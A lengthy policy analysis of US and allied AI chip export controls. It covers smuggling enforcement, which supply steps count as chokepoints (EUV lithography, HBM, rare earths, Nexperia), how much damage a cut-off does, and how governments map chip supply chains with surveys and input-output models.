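Customers may fear that a location check could become a way to monitor what they compute or to switch off their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. A well-designed check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, and publishing the code would let customers confirm that it sends nothing else. The March bill did not require remote shutdown. Some risk would remain, because a database of the locations of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for spies, and a later US government might want the system to do more.

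Other governments may object to American officials policing goods on their territory. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes fraud. Even so, US agents and Singaporean law enforcement checked Megaspeed's premises together in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people.

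Malaysia wants more information from the United States and its companies. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them, and that the government admits it lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips. However, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in 2025, and customs officers cited the lack of a permit when they announced the October seizure. Knowing which shipments to open may be a bigger problem than a lack of rules.

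A supplier can avoid some of the legal difficulty by requiring buyers to agree to inspections and tracking as a condition of sale. The host government could also carry out the checks and share the results. Its officers would know local companies better, but the United States would have to trust a government that may not want to drive away a fast-growing industry.

### Intelligence support for enforcement

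BIS mainly sees the seller's side of a smuggling scheme, through licence applications, shipping papers and visits to buyers. Intelligence agencies are more likely to see the Chinese side, such as an email about a delivery or a data centre's list of serial numbers. BIS can trace a serial number found in Shanghai to the chip's first buyer and check what else that buyer ordered.

With routine support, analysts with security clearances would search for such evidence continuously and pass it to BIS, instead of waiting for BIS to ask about a particular company. Much of the work would not need secret sources. Bloomberg traced the Shanghai rack using loan filings and a public warranty database, and a government analyst who reads Chinese could run the same search every week. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government already keeps a credible secret estimate of China's compute, and argues that the government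 needs to know who chip companies' customers are to enforce its own rules.

Megaspeed's history suggests that better information would not be enough. The Commerce Department says it identified suspicious activity through its own monitoring and therefore opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but Megaspeed was not blacklisted until November 2026. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since investigators often avoid alerting a suspect while they gather evidence.

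Intelligence is also hard to use in court, where prosecutors may have to reveal how they got it and prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. BIS needs much less evidence to refuse a licence or blacklist a company. It listed Megaspeed because it saw a significant risk of diversion, without proof of a crime. This lets BIS act while chips are still moving, but makes mistakes more likely. A company listed on secret evidence will also struggle to show that the evidence is wrong.

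## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Chinese buyers pay smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price for Nvidia chips because they cannot get enough comparable chips any other way. Export controls have much less effect on buyers who can find another supplier. Officials therefore need to know which suppliers are hard to replace, including the foreign ones their own industries rely on.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few firms can perform and that some government can shut down. Buyers have no ready substitute for it, and a replacement would take a long time to build. The AI chip industry has unusually many steps like this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of them have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

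People often confuse a chokepoint with a bottleneck, which is the step whose capacity currently limits total output, whoever controls it. An electricity shortage that delays American data centres is a bottleneck but not a chokepoint, because no foreign government can switch the power off.

Many dependencies are not chokepoints. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China restricted exports, American stores ran out. But masks are easy to make, and American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Fishman (2026) concludes in *How to Fight an Economic War* that masks were never a chokepoint.

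A country can be the biggest in a market without being a chokepoint. The United States imports more than any other country, but it takes only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country that lost the whole American market could still sell to the countries that buy the other 87%. Brazil and China both set export records in 2025 despite Trump's tariffs.

Fishman adds that a government can really shut off a supply only if doing so would hurt the target far more than itself. A government may have the legal power to shut off a supply but be unable to bear the damage to its own economy. Canada, for example, sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. But American refineries and carmakers need Canadian goods, and Washington exempted most of those goods from its 25% tariff.

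### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of how governments exploit such positions. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because using the hub that everyone else uses is cheaper. Banks around the world, for example, send each other payment messages through SWIFT, a service based in Belgium.

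A government with legal power over a hub can cut rivals off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. A government's options depend partly on its own laws. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT. With the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information but had no legal means to make them cut other countries off.

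US chip controls involve both effects. BIS denies access when it refuses a licence, and it monitors chip use when it requires exporters to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are. The two aims can conflict, because a Chinese company that loses access to a data centre also disappears from the centre's customer records.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits chip manufacturing only loosely. They tested it on financial messaging and the internet, where a hub becomes more useful as more people join. ASML is hard to replace because its lithography machines are hard to build, not because they work better when more factories own them. A rival could therefore displace ASML by good engineering alone, while a rival to SWIFT, the financial messaging network, would also have to persuade thousands of banks to move.

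### How much damage a cut-off does

A supplier's market share says little about the damage from losing it unless the buyer also knows how long a replacement would take and how long stocks would last. Suppose a supplier provides a share *s* of some input, replacing it takes *R* weeks, and stocks can fill the gap for *S* weeks. If output falls in proportion to the missing input, and the replacement arrives within a year, the share of a year's output lost is

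*s* × (*R* − *S*) / 52

| Supplier's share | Weeks to replace | Weeks that stocks cover | Year's output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 8 | 55% |
| 90% | 30 | 26 | 7% |
| 40% | 50 | 4 | 35% |

Losing a supplier with a 40% share can therefore do five times as much damage as losing one with 90%.

The formula assumes that the replacement supply arrives all at once. If it grew steadily from zero to full over the 40 weeks in the table's top row, the loss would be about 21% instead of 55%. But output can fall by more than the missing share of the input, because a factory cannot finish a product that lacks one part.

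When Ford studied its suppliers with David Simchi-Levi of MIT, it found no correlation between the amount it spent with a supplier and the profit it would lose if that supplier stopped, according to MIT News' *Hidden risk in supply chains*. The largest losses would come from makers of fairly cheap parts. The method in Simchi-Levi et al., *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, lets a company work out what a disruption would cost before it estimates how likely one is. That order also suits governments, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely Beijing is to ban a particular export next year.

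### Testing the main steps

The table applies the definition to the steps that matter most for AI chips. It lists the buyer because the time needed to replace a supplier depends on who has lost access.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who can shut it | Time to replace | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | China: late 2030s | Yes |
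| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, United States | China: after 2030 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | China: after 2030 at Nvidia's scale | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; in China, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | Nobody, against China | China: has much of it already | No |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States | China: probably years | Probably |
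| Refined rare earths | Chinese firms, about 90% | China | United States: 2 to 9 years | Yes |
| Gallium | Chinese firms, nearly all | China | United States: probably a few years | Yes, until buyers build stocks |

EUV lithography is the clearest case of a chokepoint. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the paper that gives these figures, uses ASML's own history to estimate that China will produce EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. According to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*, the bank UBS thinks China is where ASML was in 2004 and that EUV is out of its reach for the next decade.

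China has an EUV prototype, but James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that it has made no chips. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up displayed a light source for an EUV machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company put its output at just over 15 watts. By 2019 ASML was selling sources of about 250 watts, measured further along the light's path, after some power has been lost.

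Forecasters disagree much more about immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that Chinese factories use for their best chips. China began producing its own in 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. UBS expects China to mass-produce the machines within two to five years, but Low and colleagues expect commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Part of the gap may be because the forecasters are using different definitions of success. A chipmaker normally needs at least two years to test a new lithography machine and approve it for production, and Soha says no chipmaker has confirmed using the Chinese ones.

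Leading-edge fabrication is less concentrated than EUV, because Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories. But they can't quickly replace TSMC, because engineers have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before another company can make it. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre in mass production, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. The United States also depends on TSMC, and China could stop TSMC's exports by blockading Taiwan.

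Advanced packaging can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. It can limit Nvidia's output, so Epoch AI tracks which designers use TSMC's packaging capacity, TSMC's wafers and the supply of HBM each quarter. But China has packaged chips for foreign companies for decades and is good at it. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans found that US controls do not explicitly cover most of the machines that bond stacked chips together. Besi, a Dutch company and a leading maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. American controls on packaging would need Dutch and Austrian cooperation, and China may have bought many of the machines before those controls take effect.

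Three companies sell most of the software for designing advanced chips. The United States restricted their sales to China in late May 2025 and lifted the restrictions about five weeks later, while bargaining with Beijing over rare earths. The restrictions were too brief to show how well Chinese designers could manage without these suppliers. Installed copies may keep working for a while after sales stop, but designers need updates to use a new manufacturing process.

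### Memory limits Huawei's output

High-bandwidth memory is both a chokepoint for China and Huawei's current bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, using memory from four sources:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
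| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese-made HBM supports only about a sixth of the chips. Half of the chips use a slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities. These chips are reasonably good at processing a user's question but poor at generating the answer, which depends more on memory speed. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

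Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

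By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter almost as much as its shortage of memory, so officials who had learned in 2026 that memory was the problem would need to reassess what was holding Huawei back.

Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate of current smuggling is much less certain. It relies partly on unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

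Huawei's stockpile exists partly because the US government was slow to impose export controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says news of the planned HBM controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the meantime, and Huawei got most of them. These purchases gave Huawei a buffer like the 26 weeks of stock in the calculation above. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

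### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US controls barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 2 million TSMC-made logic dies reached companies acting for Huawei. TSMC had officially made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Researchers who took apart a Huawei chip found a die that matched Sophgo's order. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. In 2025 it faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

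Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million could make up to a million chips, or about 760,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted only 904,000 H100e across all Chinese-designed chips. A large part of what analysts count as China's own compute may therefore come from Taiwanese processors, often paired with Korean memory, so those chips don't prove that China could manage without foreign suppliers.

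TSMC was still a chokepoint, because no other company could make the dies in such numbers. The controls failed because neither TSMC nor the US government knew who the real customer was. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States could deny access but was not watching closely enough to use that power. A US rule from January 2025 now requires chip factories to check more closely who is ordering an advanced design. The rule might have caught Sophgo's order, but Huawei already had its dies by then.

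### Nexperia and the cheap chips in cars

In autumn 2025, a shortage of chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, stopped production lines in the car industry. The chips, which switch and regulate electric current, are simple, cheap and old-fashioned, and Nexperia has only about 5% of the market for such chips in cars.

The dispute began with Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the new US rule on subsidiaries brought Nexperia under the same restrictions (S&P Global, 2025). The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the next day. According to the law firm CMS, the economics ministry feared the company would move its expertise and production to China. China then banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which assembles most of its chips.

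Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025) reports that Honda halved production at its plant in Ontario. Honda also stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which can build about 200,000 cars a year, according to Just Auto's *Honda halts Mexico car production*.

Nexperia can meet the condition of few suppliers even though several other companies make similar chips. A carmaker has to test and approve each part before using it, so a particular car may have only one approved supplier. In Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025), people familiar with the industry said that switching suppliers could take months and that stoppages could begin within a month. If a plant had 4 weeks of stock and needed 16 weeks to approve a replacement, it would lose 12 weeks of production, or 23% of the year's output. Using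 Nexperia's 5% market share in the formula would instead give a loss of about 1%.

Nexperia was a chokepoint for months rather than years, and an unusual one because two governments each controlled part of it. The Netherlands had legal power over the company but could not make its Dongguan plant ship anything, because Beijing controlled the plant's exports. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, the White House said Beijing would ease its export ban, according to Macau Daily Times' *What to know about the crisis at chipmaker Nexperia*. A government that looks only for advanced technology would not have identified Nexperia as a chokepoint.

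### China's rare earths and gallium

China had a much stronger position in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and other machines. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven of them. Ford had to close its Chicago plant that May for lack of magnets, according to *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary by the investment firm Evli.

The October 2025 controls added five more elements and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. The United States has long claimed the same kind of power over foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the October controls after the meeting in South Korea and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, but the April licence requirements remain in force. Beijing can therefore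 still slow shipments and learn from licence applications which buyers need which materials.

Rare earths meet Fishman's test that cutting off supply must harm the target much more than the country that does it. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and their magnets in 2024. Fishman cites government researchers who estimate that losing 30% of America's supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. The GDP estimate depends heavily on the economic model behind it, and the export figure leaves out China's losses from US retaliation. The gap is large enough that both figures could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

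A new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the United States could end its dependence on China for rare earths in two years, which would still leave it exposed until well after the current truce expires.

Gallium, which goes into some specialised chips, should be easier to deal with. Factories extract it as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so countries other than China could recover it from ore they already process. The world uses less than about a thousand tonnes a year, and a government could buy a year's supply quite cheaply. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exports for American military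 use are still forbidden. The suspension would be a good time to build stocks.

### Do controls erode chokepoints?

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls give years of advantage. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is good evidence for this. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and it attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to the controls. IFP also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was always the bans on advanced chips, not money.

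The change in Huawei's chips after it lost TSMC as a supplier is better evidence of what the controls achieved than its gap with Nvidia, because Huawei might have trailed Nvidia anyway. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, used two large dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. Its successor depends much more on SMIC and uses smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies because too many large dies made by SMIC are defective. In 2025, reported yields for comparable chips were below 50% at SMIC and about 90% at TSMC.

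Opponents reply that controls give the target a reason to build its own industry. Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI chips before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the share had fallen to 50%. ASML's finance chief argues against the Match Act, saying it would push China to develop its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Both companies want to keep selling to China. The fall in Nvidia's share is also weak evidence that Chinese chips have become good replacements, because the controls had stopped Nvidia from selling its best products there.

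China was trying to replace foreign chips before the main export controls, and a 2017 government plan named hardware as a weak point in its AI industry. But the controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy slightly worse domestic equipment. Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly in etching and deposition machines but remain far behind in lithography. Controls on the tools that are easier to make are therefore likely to become less effective first.

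The dollar's power as a chokepoint has been eroding for longer. After the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, China launched its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Fishman does not think this system seriously threatens the dollar. But it could handle a good deal of trade if Washington cut China off, so that threat has lost some of its power.

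The argument about lost revenue is weaker for chips than it looks. Nvidia warned in 2025 that it would lose $5.5 billion if it could not sell the H20 to China. Shortly before that, IFP had argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so the factory capacity would go to other customers. That is right as long as chips are scarce, although Nvidia could not easily resell H20s it had already made for China. China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026. Losing those sales would hurt ASML, but it could still pay for research.

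Retaliation is the objection with the clearest evidence. China banned gallium exports to the United States the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 made the United States suspend its rule on subsidiaries within weeks of announcing it.

Some of the dispute comes from different aims. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A government that wants to bargain, or to deter an invasion of Taiwan, should encourage China to depend on American chips and keep the threat of cutting off supply in reserve. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has talked of getting China "addicted" to American chips. A government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI should cut off the supply now and accept that it can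 no longer use the threat.

The timing of controls matters as much as their aim. Suppose China would build its own EUV machines in 2042 if it could buy ASML's freely, but in 2038 under the controls. The controls would deny China the machines for 12 years, but the West would then lose four years of leverage. That trade is excellent if one expects the contest over AI to be settled by 2035, but more doubtful if one expects it to last for most of the century.

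Both groups have reason to dislike gradual controls. Fishman argues that a target starts adapting as soon as the first restriction arrives, so each further tightening often achieves less. The United States let Nvidia sell China the H800, a slightly altered H100, for nearly seven months before blocking it, and accidentally gave six months' notice of its controls on memory. China had time to stock up and good reason to start building replacements.

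## Mapping the supply chain and measuring exposure to shocks

A government that knows gallium is a chokepoint still needs a supply-chain map to work out which of its factories would stop without gallium, and how soon. The map records who makes each part, where, from what and for whom. The table shows what a useful map would include for one component of Nvidia's H200.

| Entry | Example: high-bandwidth memory for the H200 |
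|---|---|
| Firm | SK Hynix |
| Site | The particular South Korean plant that makes the stacks |
| Product | The exact grade of memory the chip was designed for |
| Flow | Stacks sent to TSMC each month |
| Stock | Finished stacks waiting at SK Hynix, TSMC or Nvidia |
| Qualified alternative | Samsung or Micron stacks that Nvidia has already tested and approved |

Most published maps show firms and products but not production sites. Such a map would have listed Nexperia as a Dutch firm without showing that most of its chips passed through a plant in China. Information about stocks and qualified alternatives is even harder to get, though these largely determine how much damage a cut-off does.

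### Why governments rarely see past the first supplier

Trade statistics are the obvious place to start, but they have no code for AI chips and can obscure where chips come from. Taiwan is the most important exporter of advanced chips, but World Trade Atlas (2026) notes that BACI, a widely used trade database, includes it in a group called "Other Asia" instead of listing it separately.

Companies know more, but they keep their supply contracts secret, and their knowledge doesn't extend far beyond their direct suppliers. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers had only 20 suppliers of its own, ASML would need to track about 100,000 relationships to map its supply chain two steps back.

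A manufacturer often can't tell which factory made the chips it uses. The company that designed a chip may have hired another company to make it, and the finished chip usually has no mark identifying the factory. If the manufacturer bought the chip from a distributor, or as part of a ready-made circuit board, it may have no contact with the designer either. One company told BIS that its suppliers refuse to share such details because they consider them proprietary.

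### Compulsory surveys in the United States

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey an industry and require companies to answer, and restricts what BIS may publish about any one company. For its microelectronics survey, BIS asked chip companies about their suppliers of materials and equipment, the production they outsource, and the end uses of their chips.

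These surveys cost the government little. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, four employees handle up to three studies at a time, at a cost of $576,876 a year. Companies spend far more, about $13.3 million a year in staff time. BIS bases that figure on a 75% response rate, which is not especially high for a survey that companies must answer by law. Recent survey subjects include frontier AI, flu vaccines and drug ingredients.

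The surveys are also slow. BIS usually delivers a report 12 to 18 months after another agency asks for one. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be 2.6 to 4.2 times as large when the report arrives. A survey is therefore a poor way to count AI chips, but a reasonable way to find out who supplies a factory with gas or circuit boards, because those suppliers change more slowly.

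#### The survey of older chips

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began a survey of older-generation chips, the kind that go into cars, medical devices and weapons, to find out how far American industry relied on Chinese foundries. These are Chinese-owned factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The bureau's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 companies that put chips in their products. Together they had almost $3 trillion in annual revenue and used more than a sixth of the world's chips by value.

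Of these companies, 44% could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries, 38% said that some did, and only 17% could rule it out. BIS estimated from the answers it got that Chinese foundries made 2.8% of the chips by number and 1.3% by value. Yet products accounting for two-thirds of the companies' sales contained, or probably contained, at least one such chip. The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips, so a 2.8% share would be nearly 50 per car.

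Which of these figures matters depends on how easily companies could replace the chips. BIS asked 22 chip suppliers about this. They said that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them, and that they already used a second foundry elsewhere for another 41%.

The 2.8% estimate is less reliable than it looks. Three large companies accounted for 80% of the Chinese-made chips that BIS identified, so the result depends heavily on their answers. Companies with little knowledge of their supply chains gave estimates similar to those of well-informed ones, but this supports the result only if they weren't guessing.

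The survey also showed that companies often lack the information they need to comply with a law Congress had already passed. From December 2027, US government agencies may not buy products containing chips from certain Chinese firms, so contractors need to identify those chips to remove them. BIS found that most products used in the defence industry probably contain at least one chip from a Chinese foundry. But where companies knew or expected this, they could name the foundry for only 23% of the products.

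### Monitoring under the European Chips Act

The European Chips Act of 2023 is best known for its subsidies and its target of raising the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. It also requires the European Commission and member states to map the industry, watch for shortages and prepare for a crisis. The Commission can compel companies to supply data once member states have formally declared a crisis, but until then it can only request it.

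The European Court of Auditors (2025) found some progress in this monitoring, but also that the Commission lacked basic facts about its own chip policy. The Commission had incomplete information on how much governments and companies had spent and would spend, and it did not know how far state aid to chip factories was contributing to EU goals. It can't fully track the subsidies in its own programme, and tracking the flow of parts between private firms will be harder.

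The Commission replied that it could not revise the strategy before June 2026, which Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, called a very long time given the pace of the technology. In autumn 2025 it held a public consultation on a second Chips Act. The value of any new act for monitoring will depend largely on whether companies must answer officials' questions before a crisis. If the duty starts only after a shortage begins, officials will be designing questionnaires while factories run out of parts.

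#### The chance-and-risk matrix

The Chips Act also gave a formal role to an industrial alliance, ALLPROS, in which chip companies, governments and the Commission work together. Its supply-chain group keeps a chance-and-risk matrix, which plots the likely effect of each risk or opportunity, in millions of euros, against the resources needed to deal with it. The alliance thinks the items that score high on both are the ones that need joint European action.

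Filling in the chart by hand takes experts weeks. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, tried to automate much of the work for five companies: Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. They had a language model read the companies' public reports and pick out every risk and opportunity. After merging duplicates, they had 76,207 items. Each item's score is

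S = category weight × recency × event factor

The category weight runs from 0.8 for local problems to 1.4 for problems that spread along the supply chain, such as geopolitical risks. The recency factor lowers the score of older items. The event factor raises the score of items connected to past events such as the 2021 chip shortage. The language model then moves the top items up or down based on their relevance to chipmaking and to Europe.

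An expert ranked ten risks and, separately, ten opportunities for each company. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, average agreement with the model was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities. Agreement on risks ranged from 0.24 for Siltronic to 0.97 for Infineon. Even this modest agreement may be inflated, because the expert could see the model's scores while ranking.

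Trade restrictions ranked among the main risks for all five companies. That is plausible, but the designers gave geopolitical items the highest weight, so these items start with a score 75% higher than those in the lowest category. Companies' public reports also tend to describe risks in general terms, so even 76,207 such items may not show an official which plant has only one approved source of a gas. The final charts score impact and urgency from 1 to 10, so someone would still have to estimate the impact in euros.

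### How input-output models work

Governments can use national accounts to estimate some parts of the supply chain they can't map. An input-output model lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of goods, so economists can trace chips through the whole economy without identifying individual suppliers.

Suppose a country has two industries, electronics and vehicles, and imports all its chips. The recipes are as follows.

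| To make $1 of | Chips | Electronics | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | $0.20 | – | $0.04 |
| Vehicles | $0.02 | $0.15 | – |

Carmakers buy only two cents' worth of chips for each dollar of output, but they also buy electronics with chips inside. Let *e* and *v* be the total value of chips needed, directly and indirectly, for a dollar of electronics and a dollar of vehicles. Then

*e* = 0.20 + 0.04*v*
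*v* = 0.02 + 0.15*e*

The solution is *e* ≈ 0.202 and *v* ≈ 0.050. A dollar of vehicles depends on five cents of chips, two and a half times what carmakers buy directly. Real models solve the same equations for dozens of industries in many countries. In matrix form, the answer is **c**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹, where **c** lists each industry's direct chip purchases and **A** lists what the industries buy from one another.

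In *Hidden Exposure*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used this kind of data to show that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, much more than ordinary trade statistics suggest. They still thought the reliance was fairly modest for the economy as a whole.

#### From exposure to loss

Now suppose the country's final customers buy $50 billion of electronics and $100 billion of vehicles a year. Making these takes about $15.1 billion of chips. A war abroad cuts off 40% of the chips, worth $6 billion. If no one can change the recipes and every industry shrinks equally, sales to final customers fall by 40%, or $60 billion, which is ten times the value of the missing chips.

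The loss changes a great deal if someone decides who gets the remaining chips.

| Who gets the remaining chips first | Lost sales to final customers |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in equal proportion | $60 billion |
| Makers of vehicles and the parts for them | $30 billion |
| Makers of electronics for final customers | $105 billion |

Vehicles rank higher because they need fewer chips per dollar of sales. A real government would also have to consider hospitals and air defences, whose importance has little to do with their price.

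The loss from a shortage also changes over time. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) compares the short run, when companies are stuck with their existing suppliers, with the long run, when they have had time to adapt. In the short run, the loss depends on the value of all the finished goods that the shortage stops, which is $60 billion in the example. In the long run, it depends only on the value of the missing input, which is $6 billion. Most earlier research studied only the long run, so it would have estimated the loss in this example at a tenth of its short-run size.

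### Is China more exposed than the United States?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a study by Daniel Carey that traced chips through input-output tables for China and the United States. He modelled the effects of a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and of decoupling, a break in the chip trade between rival economies. He estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

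One likely reason is that China assembles so much of the world's electronics. A Chinese factory that assembles phones for American customers would stop without chips, but those customers would also not get their phones. Some of the harm that a model assigns to Chinese industry would therefore also reach consumers abroad.

In other estimates, China would also suffer more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. Bloomberg Economics estimates that in the first year of a war over Taiwan, GDP would fall by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, a ratio of 1.7 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The American economy is about one and a half times as large as China's, so the losses in dollars would be nearly equal. A confidential 2022 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, a ratio of about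 1.5 (reported in Lahiri, *Washington's Nightmare*, 2026).

The three ratios measure somewhat different things. Bloomberg's scenario is a war, so it covers more than the loss of chips. For an earlier version, according to The Columbian, Bloomberg's economists used input-output data to model the chip shortage, then a separate trade model that represented sanctions and export controls as higher trade barriers.

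Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production differ. Bloomberg says Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, while ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, says it has 92% of manufacturing capacity for the most complex ones. The two probably define "advanced" differently. Using 92% instead of 62% in a model would make the initial shock about 50% larger.

ITIF also cites a measure of exposure based on price. Economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated that a major disruption to chip trade with Taiwan could raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. That estimate would help a company plan its budget, but it is little help in assessing the harm to buyers who can't get chips at all.

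The ranking of the two countries reverses for materials. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* used a network model of trade in the inputs to microelectronics and found that the United States was generally more dependent on foreign suppliers than China was, and particularly exposed to exporters of processed inputs in China, Britain and the EU. An official who used Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 in an argument about rare earths would therefore be wrong about which country is in the weaker position.

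### What input-output models leave out

These models treat a whole industry as if it made one product. The OECD's tables, which many researchers use, cover 66 countries but only 46 industries. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Value Chain* (Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues, 2022) separates chips from the broader electronics industry using detailed figures that only some countries publish. Even then, the model distinguishes a cheap Nexperia chip from an H200 only by price, so it can't show that a car is useless without the Nexperia chip but doesn't need the H200.

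Haramboure and colleagues also list dependence on machinery as a weakness. Input-output tables record what a factory uses up in a year, such as gases and wafers. National accounts treat a lithography machine as an investment, so a standard input-output model mostly leaves out chipmakers' dependence on ASML, which makes these machines.

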